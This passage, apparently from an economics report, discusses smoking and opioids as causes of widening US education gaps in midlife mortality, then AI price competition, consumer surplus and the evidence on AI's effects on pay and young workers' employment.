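Foote, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Widening Divides in US Midlife Mortality*, looked for an explanation that also fits the differences between states. Between 1992 and 2019, yearly deaths per 100,000 people aged 25 to 64 without a degree fell from 521 to 385 in New York but rose from 393 to 472 in Montana. Graduates' death rates fell to similar levels in both states. Deaths of despair can't account for this pattern, because they also surged in low-mortality urban states such as New Jersey.

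Smoking fits the pattern much better. Between 1992 and 2019, yearly deaths among people without degrees fell by about 100 per 100,000 in counties where fewer than 20 percent of them smoked, and rose by about 100 where at least 30 percent did. Foote and colleagues explained just under a quarter of the differences between counties using only their starting death rates and how urban they were. Adding smoking raised this to 46 percent. Adding obesity, income, employment, manufacturing, exposure to Chinese imports and state policy as well raised it only to 50 percent. When they compared states, smoking explained 73 percent of the differences and income 51 percent, but income added little once they had counted smoking.

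Since 1992, the share of people who smoke has fallen slightly more among those without degrees than among graduates. Foote and colleagues argue that smoking could still widen the gap because it kills decades later. Cigarette sales per adult peaked in 1963, but lung cancer deaths peaked in 1990 among men and in 1998 among women. A 60-year-old's risk depends on a lifetime of smoking, and graduates gave up cigarettes a generation earlier. In 1992–93, 41 percent of graduates aged 55 to 64 had never smoked, compared with 43 percent of people that age without degrees. By 2018–19, the figures were 76 and 56 percent.

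Case and Deaton point out that lung cancer is almost the only major cause of death for which the gap is closing, whereas if smoking caused the growing gap, its effect should be clearest there. Foote and colleagues reply that better screening and treatment have made lung cancer less deadly, and that smoking kills more people through heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease and other cancers than through lung cancer.

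This reply is only partly convincing. Two-year survival among men with the most common type of lung cancer rose from 26 percent for those diagnosed in 2001 to 35 percent for those diagnosed in 2014. That would cut deaths within two years by only about an eighth, which seems too little to narrow a gap that smoking histories should have widened, though newer drugs have since improved survival further. The risk of a heart attack also falls much faster after someone quits smoking than the risk of lung cancer does. So if less-educated people quitting has begun to close the lung cancer gap, the heart disease gap should have started closing too, but it is still growing.

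Another objection is that Europeans smoke more than Americans but live longer. Foote and colleagues found that American smokers went through far more cigarettes each, averaging about 30 a day until the mid-1990s. In France, 30 percent of people aged 25 to 34 smoked daily in 2014, compared with 16 percent of those aged 55 to 64, which means many French smokers haven't yet reached the ages at which most smoking deaths occur.

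### Counting 33 million deaths

A 2026 study in the journal *Nature Health* reached an even stronger conclusion about smoking. According to Oxford Population Health, the university department that helped lead it, the researchers examined 33 million American death records and estimated 3.2 million excess deaths between 1992 and 2019 among White adults with 12 years of schooling or less. They attributed 63 percent of these deaths to smoking, 3 percent to opioids and 1 percent to cirrhosis, which heavy drinking often causes.

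Death certificates don't reliably record how much someone smoked, so the researchers estimated each group's smoking from its lung cancer death rate. They then calculated how many deaths from heart disease, lung disease and other cancers were probably due to tobacco. This method could overstate the effect of smoking if less-educated patients get later diagnoses or worse care, because more of them would die of lung cancer even if they had smoked no more than other people.

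The study also found that a 30-year-old White man with 11 years of schooling or less had a 65 percent risk of dying before 80 at the start of the period and 79 percent by the end. Selection probably affects this figure more than it affects the gap between graduates and everyone else, because far fewer people now leave school so early, and those who do may be a less healthy group than before. The researchers thought such changes were unlikely to alter their main findings.

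The 3 percent figure for opioids contradicts Case and Deaton less than it seems to. The study counts deaths, so an overdose at 30 counts the same as a heart attack at 75, though the overdose takes away about 50 years of life and the heart attack about 12. It also covers almost three decades, and opioid deaths were most common after 2010. Smoking could explain most of the excess deaths over the whole period while drugs explain most of the fall in life expectancy at the end of it.

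### The supply of opioids

Poor job prospects might make people more likely to misuse drugs, but overdoses also depend on which drugs people can get. Purdue Pharma introduced the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it to cancer patients and their doctors. Foote and colleagues cite research finding that prescription opioid use grew most in areas with high cancer rates, and that Purdue focused on places where many people received disability benefits. Those areas also had more smokers, so part of the link between smoking and overdoses may come from where Purdue marketed the drug.

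Abby Alpert and three other economists (2022) tested the role of supply more directly. Five states required doctors to use special forms to prescribe drugs like OxyContin, and Purdue marketed OxyContin less in those states. Overdose deaths later grew much more slowly there than elsewhere. Christopher Ruhm (2019) estimated that worsening local economies explain less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. These studies suggest that supply mattered more than economic despair, though despair could still help explain who became addicted.

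Foote and colleagues also suggest that smoking itself makes people more vulnerable to drugs. In one experiment, mice exposed to nicotine for a week were 78 percent more likely to prefer places where the water contained cocaine. This is only weak evidence about the causes of West Virginia's overdose rate. Foote and colleagues accept that a shared cause, such as despair, might lead people both to smoke and to take opioids.

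### Growth without longer lives

Economic growth does not always make most people's lives longer. In the United States, income per head rose between 2010 and 2019, but life expectancy fell for the two-thirds of adults without a bachelor's degree.

Between 1992 and 2019, the gap in life expectancy between Americans with and without a degree grew by 3.7 years. Foote and colleagues value that growth at $39 trillion, nearly two years of American output. They multiply the 3.7 years by the 105.3 million people aged 25 to 64 without a degree, and count each year of life as $100,000. This treats the whole shortfall as a loss, which assumes that people without degrees could have gained as fast as graduates did.

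The timing weakens the claim that inequality caused the decline. Pay gaps widened sharply in the 1980s, but life expectancy kept rising for people without degrees until 2010. It fell during the 2010s, even though median household income grew quickly again from 2013. Case and Deaton could answer that hardship, like smoking, harms people over decades. They trace the disadvantage of people without degrees to those born after 1950, who came of age from about 1970.

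Economic hardship may also have caused early deaths by leading people to smoke more. Surveys found more smoking in the places most vulnerable to NAFTA. If job losses did increase smoking, comparing counties with the same smoking rate, as Foote and colleagues do, would hide some of the harm from those losses. They also can't explain why less-educated people smoke so much more in some places than in others.

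Overdose deaths fell by a quarter in a single year while the gap between high and low incomes hardly changed, which suggests that survival can improve quickly without incomes becoming more equal. The effects of smoking will take much longer to fade. Foote and colleagues predict that falling smoking rates will narrow the gap in death rates between graduates and other Americans by only about 8 percent by 2035.

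## Whether AI's gains would reach people as lower prices

People whose pay doesn't rise can still gain from growth if the things they buy get cheaper. The farmer in the village with the loom gained this way, but how much depended on whether the merchant had competitors.

Suppose a roll of handmade cloth costs 10 to make and the loom makes one for 4. A merchant with the only loom can charge 9, just low enough to take the weaver's customers, and keep 5 of the 6 saved. If a second merchant buys a loom, each can win the other's customers by charging a little less. The price falls toward 4 and nearly the whole saving goes to buyers, an effect economists call pass-through.

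### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus estimated the usual split in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits beyond an ordinary return on investment that innovators earn until rivals copy them. If innovators kept much of the value they created, profits should jump when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus found that profits in American business responded only weakly to productivity growth from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of an innovation's value and that this share shrinks by about a fifth each year. Over the innovation's whole life, they keep about 2.2 percent.

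At these rates, an invention that saves $100 a year would earn its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 in total, while the savings continue indefinitely. The maker's share of the savings is 2.2 percent if we discount later years by 9 percent a year, and 1.4 percent if we discount them by 5 percent.

The estimate is an average for the whole economy. Some productivity growth comes from things nobody owns, such as workers learning on the job, and this lowers the innovators' apparent share. Nordhaus also counted only profits, so he missed what innovators took as pay. His data end in 2001, and some economists think large firms have gained a lot of market power since 1980. People who buy more also get more of the 98 percent that innovators don't keep.

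### How fast AI has become cheaper

Companies that make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracked what it costs to match a fixed score on a standard test. GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By December 2024, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a test of doctoral-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens, about 1/300 of the price.

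Falling token prices exaggerate how much cheaper AI has become, because many newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and so use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. The researchers attributed a factor of about three to better methods, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition.

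But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. Although competition has quickly made existing abilities cheap, people who need the newest ones may pay more than before.

LLM prices fell again in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes a price war between the two companies. OpenAI introduced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million input tokens, cut the price to $0.20 in July, and replaced the model in September with one that costs $0.10. Woolf thinks the two companies were reacting to each other and to cheap rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Companies that rent out the same open-weight model sell the same product, so they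 have little power to charge more than it costs them.

Some of the fall in average prices comes from customers switching to cheaper models. According to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, the average price American businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic per token fell 48 percent between February and October (Phillips, *The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026). Cheaper tokens have also led to much more use. From October to November, paid use rose 79 percent and the average price fell 39 percent, so spending rose only 8 percent (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026).

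### Whether the low prices can last

Some of the money that customers save comes from investors. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that competition had pushed AI companies to price aggressively, and that OpenAI would probably spend $14 billion more than it took in during 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that by November the rent for the specialized chips that run AI had risen while token prices had fallen, which makes lasting profits unlikely soon. Selling below cost transfers wealth from investors to customers only as long as investors cover the losses.

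Prices can also rise with demand. The Chinese company Zhipu raised its token prices by 83 percent in early 2026, as Fast Company Middle East (2026) reported. By June, price cuts were spreading in China again, and DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026).

Prices are very unlikely to return to 2023 levels, though. Even if investors lose patience, the better methods that Gundlach and colleagues measured will still exist, and so will the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

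### What free AI is worth to its users

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. Official output figures count goods at their price, so they leave out nearly all of the benefit these people get. Economists can estimate this benefit, the consumer surplus, by asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of a group of American adults who use AI a random amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who refused at each amount, they estimated the average value of a month's access. It was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, the March value comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer figure of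 $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

The companies collected much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. Even if Americans had spent all of it, the companies would have received about 11 percent of the total value to American consumers, before paying their costs. An estimate for 2024, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put consumer surplus at $97 billion and the companies' American revenue at about $7 billion.

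This value is very unevenly spread. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, so a minority who value it highly account for most of the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequent use was the best predictor of placing a high value on AI, that income mattered only a little, and that a college degree made no clear difference. About 44 percent of working-age adults didn't use AI at all and got none of this surplus.

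The survey answers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to give something up. The average could also be too low, because 12 percent of people refused even $500 and the calculation leaves out any value above that.

Some of the value may also be competitive. An employee who uses AI to keep up with colleagues might want a large payment to give it up, even if everyone in the office would be just as well off if none of them had it. Adding up their individual answers would then overstate their combined gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use AI for work do value it more, but this could equally be because AI makes them more productive.

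### What could stop prices from falling

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that AI has features that could let a few companies dominate. Barr summarized their argument in his July 2026 speech. Training a model is expensive, but serving another customer costs little. If training costs $10 billion and each customer costs $20 a year to serve, a company with 100 million customers has to charge $120 each to recover its costs in a year, but one with 500 million has to charge only $40. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and take its customers. If two companies of equal size fight a price war, the price can fall toward $20, too low for either to recover its training costs. If one eventually quits, the other can raise its prices.

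Companies also use AI to develop better AI. Whoever has the best model can improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage might grow until no rival or open-weight model is a good substitute. Barr described this as one possible outcome.

The market doesn't look like that yet. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month of a new model's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued them, which suggests that most people could switch without losing much. However, one would also expect a price war among several companies shortly before some of them give up.

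### Competition and monopoly in one model

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. In its model, some workers do tasks that AI can also do, and others build AI or work alongside it. The table applies the paper's formulas to an economy that produces 100 units of goods before AI arrives, and assumes AI becomes four times as productive as the minimum needed to compete with workers. The figures are amounts of goods, so they already include any gain from lower prices.

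| Who receives the goods | Before AI | Many AI makers | One AI maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers AI can replace | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Workers who build AI or work alongside it | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI maker's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 119 |

When many companies make AI, they charge only what it costs them, and the economy grows by a quarter. A monopolist earns more by supplying less than half as much AI work and charging about 40 percent more. It makes a profit of 12, but the economy's total is 6 lower than with many companies.

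Workers whom AI can replace are worse off when AI suppliers compete than when one has a monopoly. Employers won't pay these workers more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so each fall in the price of AI cuts their pay. They lose more in wages than they gain from lower prices. But the economy produces more under competition, and Jackson and Kanik show that if some of the extra output goes to compensating these workers, all workers can end up better off than under monopoly.

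Jackson and Kanik's model holds AI's productivity fixed when it compares the two industries. If a monopolist spent more of its profits on research, AI might improve faster, and they leave open whether this could outweigh the lost output.

### Why cheap AI might not lower the rent

Even if companies pass on all their cost savings, a household saves only on the things AI makes cheaper. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, including $6,000 on things AI can make much more cheaply, such as software, entertainment and help with taxes. If the prices of those things fall by 90 percent, they cost the household $600, and the same purchases overall cost $54,600, or 9 percent less.

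Further progress then adds little. If the price falls by another 90 percent, the household saves only $540 more, or about 1 percent of its spending. Even if these things become free, the total saving can't exceed 10 percent. To save much more, the household would need AI to lower its larger bills.

Housing takes about a third of the average American household's spending, and in expensive cities land makes up much of its price. AI might design a house for almost nothing, and robots might build it cheaply, but neither can create more land near the center of a city or change the rules that limit building there. If AI raises local incomes, people may simply bid more for the same homes. In the example, a 27 percent rise in a $20,000 rent would cancel the $5,400 saving. Jackson and Kanik note that owners of scarce things that AI production needs, such as land and energy, would also receive part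 of the gains. The rising rent for AI chips is an early example.

Care and schooling are expensive mainly because they take a lot of human time. Nurses and teachers get raises when other work becomes more productive, just as barbers' pay rose with bakers' even though barbers cut hair no faster. William Baumol and William Bowen argued in 1966, using the performing arts as their example, that this makes such services ever more expensive compared with factory goods. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the pay of nurses and teachers rises in line with the whole economy. That is good for them, but it means hospitals and schools don't get cheaper relative to people's incomes.

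AI could still reduce some of these costs. If paperwork makes up a fifth of a hospital's costs and AI halves that expense, the hospital can charge 10 percent less, though it may not do so unless it has to compete for patients. AI tutors could replace some lessons, and AI could answer many questions that people now take to a doctor. But parents also pay schools to look after their children, and a person who can't get out of bed needs someone, or a very capable robot, to help. How far prices fall will depend on how much of this work machines can do and how much of it people still want humans to do.

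### Whether builders or users will keep the gains

*Who gains in an AI-supercharged economy?* (2026), a Japan Times commentary, argues that the biggest rewards will shift from the companies that build AI to those who use it. Nordhaus's estimate, the price war and the ease with which customers switch all support this.

Investors seem to expect AI's builders to do well. The largest American cloud companies will spend about $800 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Goldman Sachs forecasts that Phillips cites. A 10 percent return on that spending would require about $190 billion in annual profit, slightly more than American consumers now gain from AI. Builders could earn that without keeping much of what users gain, because Nordhaus's 2 percent doesn't include ordinary returns on investment. But if AI proves less valuable than investors hope,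 builders will have to charge more or lose money.

So far, users seem to get most of the gains, at least from abilities that several companies can offer. That would change if one company got so far ahead that no other could offer a good substitute. Its owners could then keep much more than 2 percent of the gains, and few people own many shares.

Businesses buy many of the tokens, and they pass their savings on to households only if they face competition themselves. A law firm that uses AI to draft a contract in one hour instead of ten can keep charging for ten hours until another firm offers a lower price.

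## What AI has done to pay and jobs so far

Most households live mainly on what they earn, so cheaper software and legal advice can't make up for a lost job. Experiments show that AI can make people much more productive at particular tasks and often helps the weakest workers most. Pay and employment records show much smaller effects, except that employers have hired fewer young people in some jobs that AI can do.

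### Beginners gain most on the task itself

In 2020 and 2021 a large software company gave its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. It ran on a predecessor of ChatGPT and had learned from the company's past chats. Agents got it at different times, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Across more than 5,000 agents, it raised problems resolved per hour by 15 percent. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 to 34 percent. Leigh (2026) notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that an agent with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced agents hardly improved, and the best agents gained little,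 even though their chats had in effect taught the assistant what to say.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave about 450 college-educated professionals two writing assignments, such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent. People who had done worst on the first assignment improved most.

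Both studies compared people in similar jobs, so we can learn little from them about the gap between people with more and less education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested whether AI narrows that gap among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Half could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller, because scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.83 in the more educated group.

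The participants then answered more questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had learned something. But they again trailed the more educated people, by 0.20, because AI had helped them do the task without teaching them all the skills behind it.

Other studies found that stronger workers gained more. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found gains mainly among experienced developers in a study of over 160,000 software developers. In a university debating competition, the better debaters gained more from AI. Differences in how people use AI may be one reason. In the chat logs from Argentina, the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant better. AI may narrow gaps between workers when it can supply most of a good answer, and widen them when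 the user has to judge whether the answer is good.

### Why faster work may not raise pay

None of these experiments measured the effect on pay. Suppose a writer at an agency finishes six reports a week, which the agency sells for $400 each. An AI tool cuts the time per report by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, so the writer can finish ten.

| | Before the tool | Only this agency has the tool | Every agency has the tool |
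|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per writer each week | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Price of a report | $400 | about $400 | $240 |
| Sales per writer each week | $2,400 | about $4,000 | $2,400 |

While only one agency has the tool, it can win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, and each of its writers brings in about $1,600 more a week. Writers get some of this money only if they can bargain for it, usually because another employer would pay them more. Agencies without the tool have no reason to pay them more. The tool also makes beginners nearly as good as veterans, so if a veteran asks for a raise, the agency can hire a beginner instead.

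Once every agency has the tool, competition pushes the price down toward $240. Each writer again brings in $2,400 a week, so the agencies can't pay writers more than before, and customers benefit from the lower price.

The number of writing jobs depends on how many more reports customers buy at the lower price. If they buy the same number as before, four writers in ten lose their jobs. If they buy two-thirds more, the agencies need as many writers as before, and if they buy three times as many, the agencies have to hire.

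A large gain on one task can also be a small gain for the whole job. If writing takes up a quarter of someone's week, cutting writing time by 40 percent frees only a tenth of the week. The employer benefits only if the worker does something useful with that time.

### No effect on pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for AI's effects on pay in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT's release.

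By December 2024 there was no difference in earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the software and training, 93 percent of workers had used chatbots and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day.

In an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at only 3 percent. If all of that saving had gone into pay, they would probably have detected the increase. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work.

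Chatbot users changed occupation more often than other workers. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the users who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to change the average. People who change jobs often do so for higher pay, so chatbots may not have caused much of the difference.

Makridis and Johnston object that Danish pay may respond more slowly because union agreements cover about 82 percent of Danish workers, compared with about 12 percent of Americans. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that most workers in the occupations they studied negotiate with their employers every year, and they found no effect even where pay is most flexible.

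Comparing users with non-users has a larger weakness. If AI lowers the price of bookkeeping everywhere, bookkeepers who use it and bookkeepers who don't both lose income, but the comparison shows no difference. The data also end in 2024, before most companies had AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own instead of answering one question at a time.

### Twenty-nine cents of each dollar

Makridis and Johnston studied whole industries instead, using administrative records that covered more than 95 percent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They estimated each industry's exposure to AI in each state from its mix of occupations before the pandemic. Exposure means the share of work made up of tasks that AI could do or speed up. They then tested whether output, jobs and pay grew faster where exposure was higher, after allowing for changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry.

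By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with about 10 percent more output, 3.9 percent more jobs and a 4.8 percent larger total wage bill. Wages make up about 60 percent of output in these industries. At those rates, an industry that had produced $100 and paid $60 in wages would produce about $110 and pay about $62.90. Workers would get $2.90 of the extra $10, or 29 percent, and the owners of capital would get the rest.

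Most of those 29 cents went to newly hired people. Total pay grew only about 1 percent more than the number of jobs, so average pay rose about 1 percent, while output per worker rose about 6 percent.

The 29-cent figure is rough. The working paper behind it, *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis 2026), gives the output gain as 7 percent. If that were the right figure to compare with the same rise in wages, workers would get 41 cents. The paper also says that labor's share of output falls by five percentage points, but its numbers imply a fall of about three, from 60 to about 57 percent.

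The growth began in 2021, so it is also doubtful how much of it came from AI. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but GitHub didn't open Copilot to everyone until June 2022. Industries with many office workers may have done well in 2021 partly because their staff could work from home. The study's design also can't show how many of the new jobs displaced jobs in less exposed industries.

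Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI needs a human to work with it, but didn't change significantly where AI can do the task alone, and total wages there fell slightly. The job gains came almost entirely in states where workers had changed jobs often before AI arrived, which fits the idea that workers gain more when they can easily leave.

Leigh notes that AI could narrow the gaps between workers while making society less equal overall. Suppose a firm pays a junior employee 40 and a senior one 60, and its owner earns 100. After the firm adopts AI, they earn 48, 62 and 140. All three earn more, and the pay gap between the employees has shrunk from 20 to 14, but the employees' share of the total has fallen from 50 to 44 percent.

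### Graduates use AI more

AI can narrow the gap between graduates and other workers only if the others use it. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited in July 2026, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

Suppose AI raises the output of less educated users by 30 percent and that of highly educated users by 15 percent. Because the highly educated group uses AI more, the average gain would be about 6.5 percent for that group and 3 percent for the less educated group. AI would help each less educated user twice as much and still widen the gap between the groups. Makridis and Johnston found a gap in the same direction in pay. By 2023–24, more exposure to AI had raised graduates' hourly wages by 1.4 percent and other workers' by about 0.5 percent.

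Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed employed people the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. Managers and people in business, finance and computing used it most, and people in personal services, such as hairdressers, used it least. Use also varied greatly among people doing the same task, and no task had more than 70 percent of its workers using AI for it.

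Bick and colleagues also checked the exposure scores that many studies of AI and jobs rely on. The scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerks used AI much less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. If clerical jobs decline, researchers who rely on exposure scores could attribute the decline to AI even where few clerks or their employers use it.

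### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that people are losing jobs to AI comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The study follows a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total and ranks occupations by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15 percent lower in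 July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The employment gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they mainly use it to help them work. Young workers fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did well in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice and mentoring, which may be harder for AI to copy.

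Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and part of it began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The study's ADP sample includes few very small firms and a disproportionate share of workers in exposed occupations.

Remote work is another possible cause. It makes new employees harder to train, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that remote work could explain the decline, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for it. Brookings researchers add that exposed occupations may differ from others in how much firms overhired during the pandemic. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that young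 people in these occupations fell behind in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. A weak job market could therefore produce some of this pattern without AI.

Evidence from Denmark gives a further reason for doubt. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment also fell there in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. This comparison would miss one possible effect, though, because firms in both groups might have held back from hiring in the expectation that AI would do the work later.

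However, interest rates peaked long before mid-2026, and the American gap kept widening. Meng and Chen also cite Tucker (2026), which found a 12.4 percent decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in detailed government data and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it may account for much less than the full 19 percent.

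### Small effects in Australia, and what they can't rule out

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked for the same pattern in 355 occupations. Its report *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) found that employment grew by 5.6 percent between November 2022 and February 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. The department's statistical model suggests that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 2 percent fewer workers than it would have had if earlier trends had continued.

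That estimate loses statistical significance if DEWR leaves out the pandemic years or uses either of two other exposure measures. Many of the exposed jobs, such as filing clerks and typists, were already disappearing before ChatGPT. Employment has grown slightly faster among Australians aged 20 to 24 than among older people. DEWR didn't measure wages or whether employers used AI.

Studies that find no effect of AI on jobs can still be unable to rule out a sizable one. Meng and Chen note that American workers spent only about 4 to 6 percent of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all their working time. If employers had turned every hour saved into job cuts, roughly two to three million jobs would have been lost. Meng and Chen repeated two comparisons of American occupations that had found no clear effect, and neither could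 rule out a loss on that scale. One came close, since its data allowed a fall in employment of up to about 0.39 percent for each 1 percent of work time spent using AI, and turning all the savings into job cuts would have required a fall of about 0.36 percent.

### Unemployment and layoffs

If two or three million people had lost their jobs, unemployment would probably have risen unless most of them had found other work or stopped looking. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. But hiring had stalled, and the unemployment rate leaves out graduates who go back to college because they can't find a first job.

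Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The true number could be higher or lower, because a company might blame AI when that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or avoid mentioning AI to keep its staff calm. The count also leaves out reduced hiring, which seems to account for most of the effect on young workers.

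Goldman Sachs says AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that building data centers has raised construction employment to 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. That is more than the number of AI layoffs, but few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians, and the construction jobs will last only as long as the building does.

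### Barr's two scenarios

In his July 2026 speech, Barr described two ways that AI could affect inequality. In the first, it replaces workers, including young graduates whose skills it can easily copy. People with access to the most advanced and expensive models gain an advantage over those with basic ones, and a few AI companies collect most of the profits. In the second, AI gives many people tutoring and expert help that only some could afford before, raises the productivity of less skilled workers most, and creates new occupations. Barr cited the spreadsheet as a technology that improved a job without eliminating it, because it took over simple bookkeeping and made accountants more productive.

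The payroll data on young workers fit Barr's first scenario, which he presented as the worst case, and the experiments with support agents and writers fit the second, which he presented as the best case. He did not say which was more likely.

In November Barr still saw little displacement, and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he told an audience at Yale that the country should prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" because workers would struggle to adjust to rapid change. He thought the outcome would depend partly on whether competition made AI cheap enough for small businesses to use and grow. In July he had also named education, job training and taxes as factors, and pointed out that the Federal Reserve controls none of them.

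## What happens to pay and ownership if machines can do nearly all work

Pay and hiring records cover only the period so far, in which AI has done a small part of most jobs. Economists therefore use models to work out what would happen if machines did most of the work. The models show which assumptions lead pay to rise, stand still or collapse, though they can't predict when machines will reach that point. The outcome depends mainly on whether people can still do some necessary work that machines can't, and on how fast the stock of machines grows.

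### How automation lowers and raises pay

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) described production as a long list of tasks divided between people and machines. Automating a task has two opposite effects on pay. The people who used to do it must compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. But the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more work done on the remaining tasks, which raises pay. Firms also keep inventing new tasks that people do at first, and these raise the demand for labor again.

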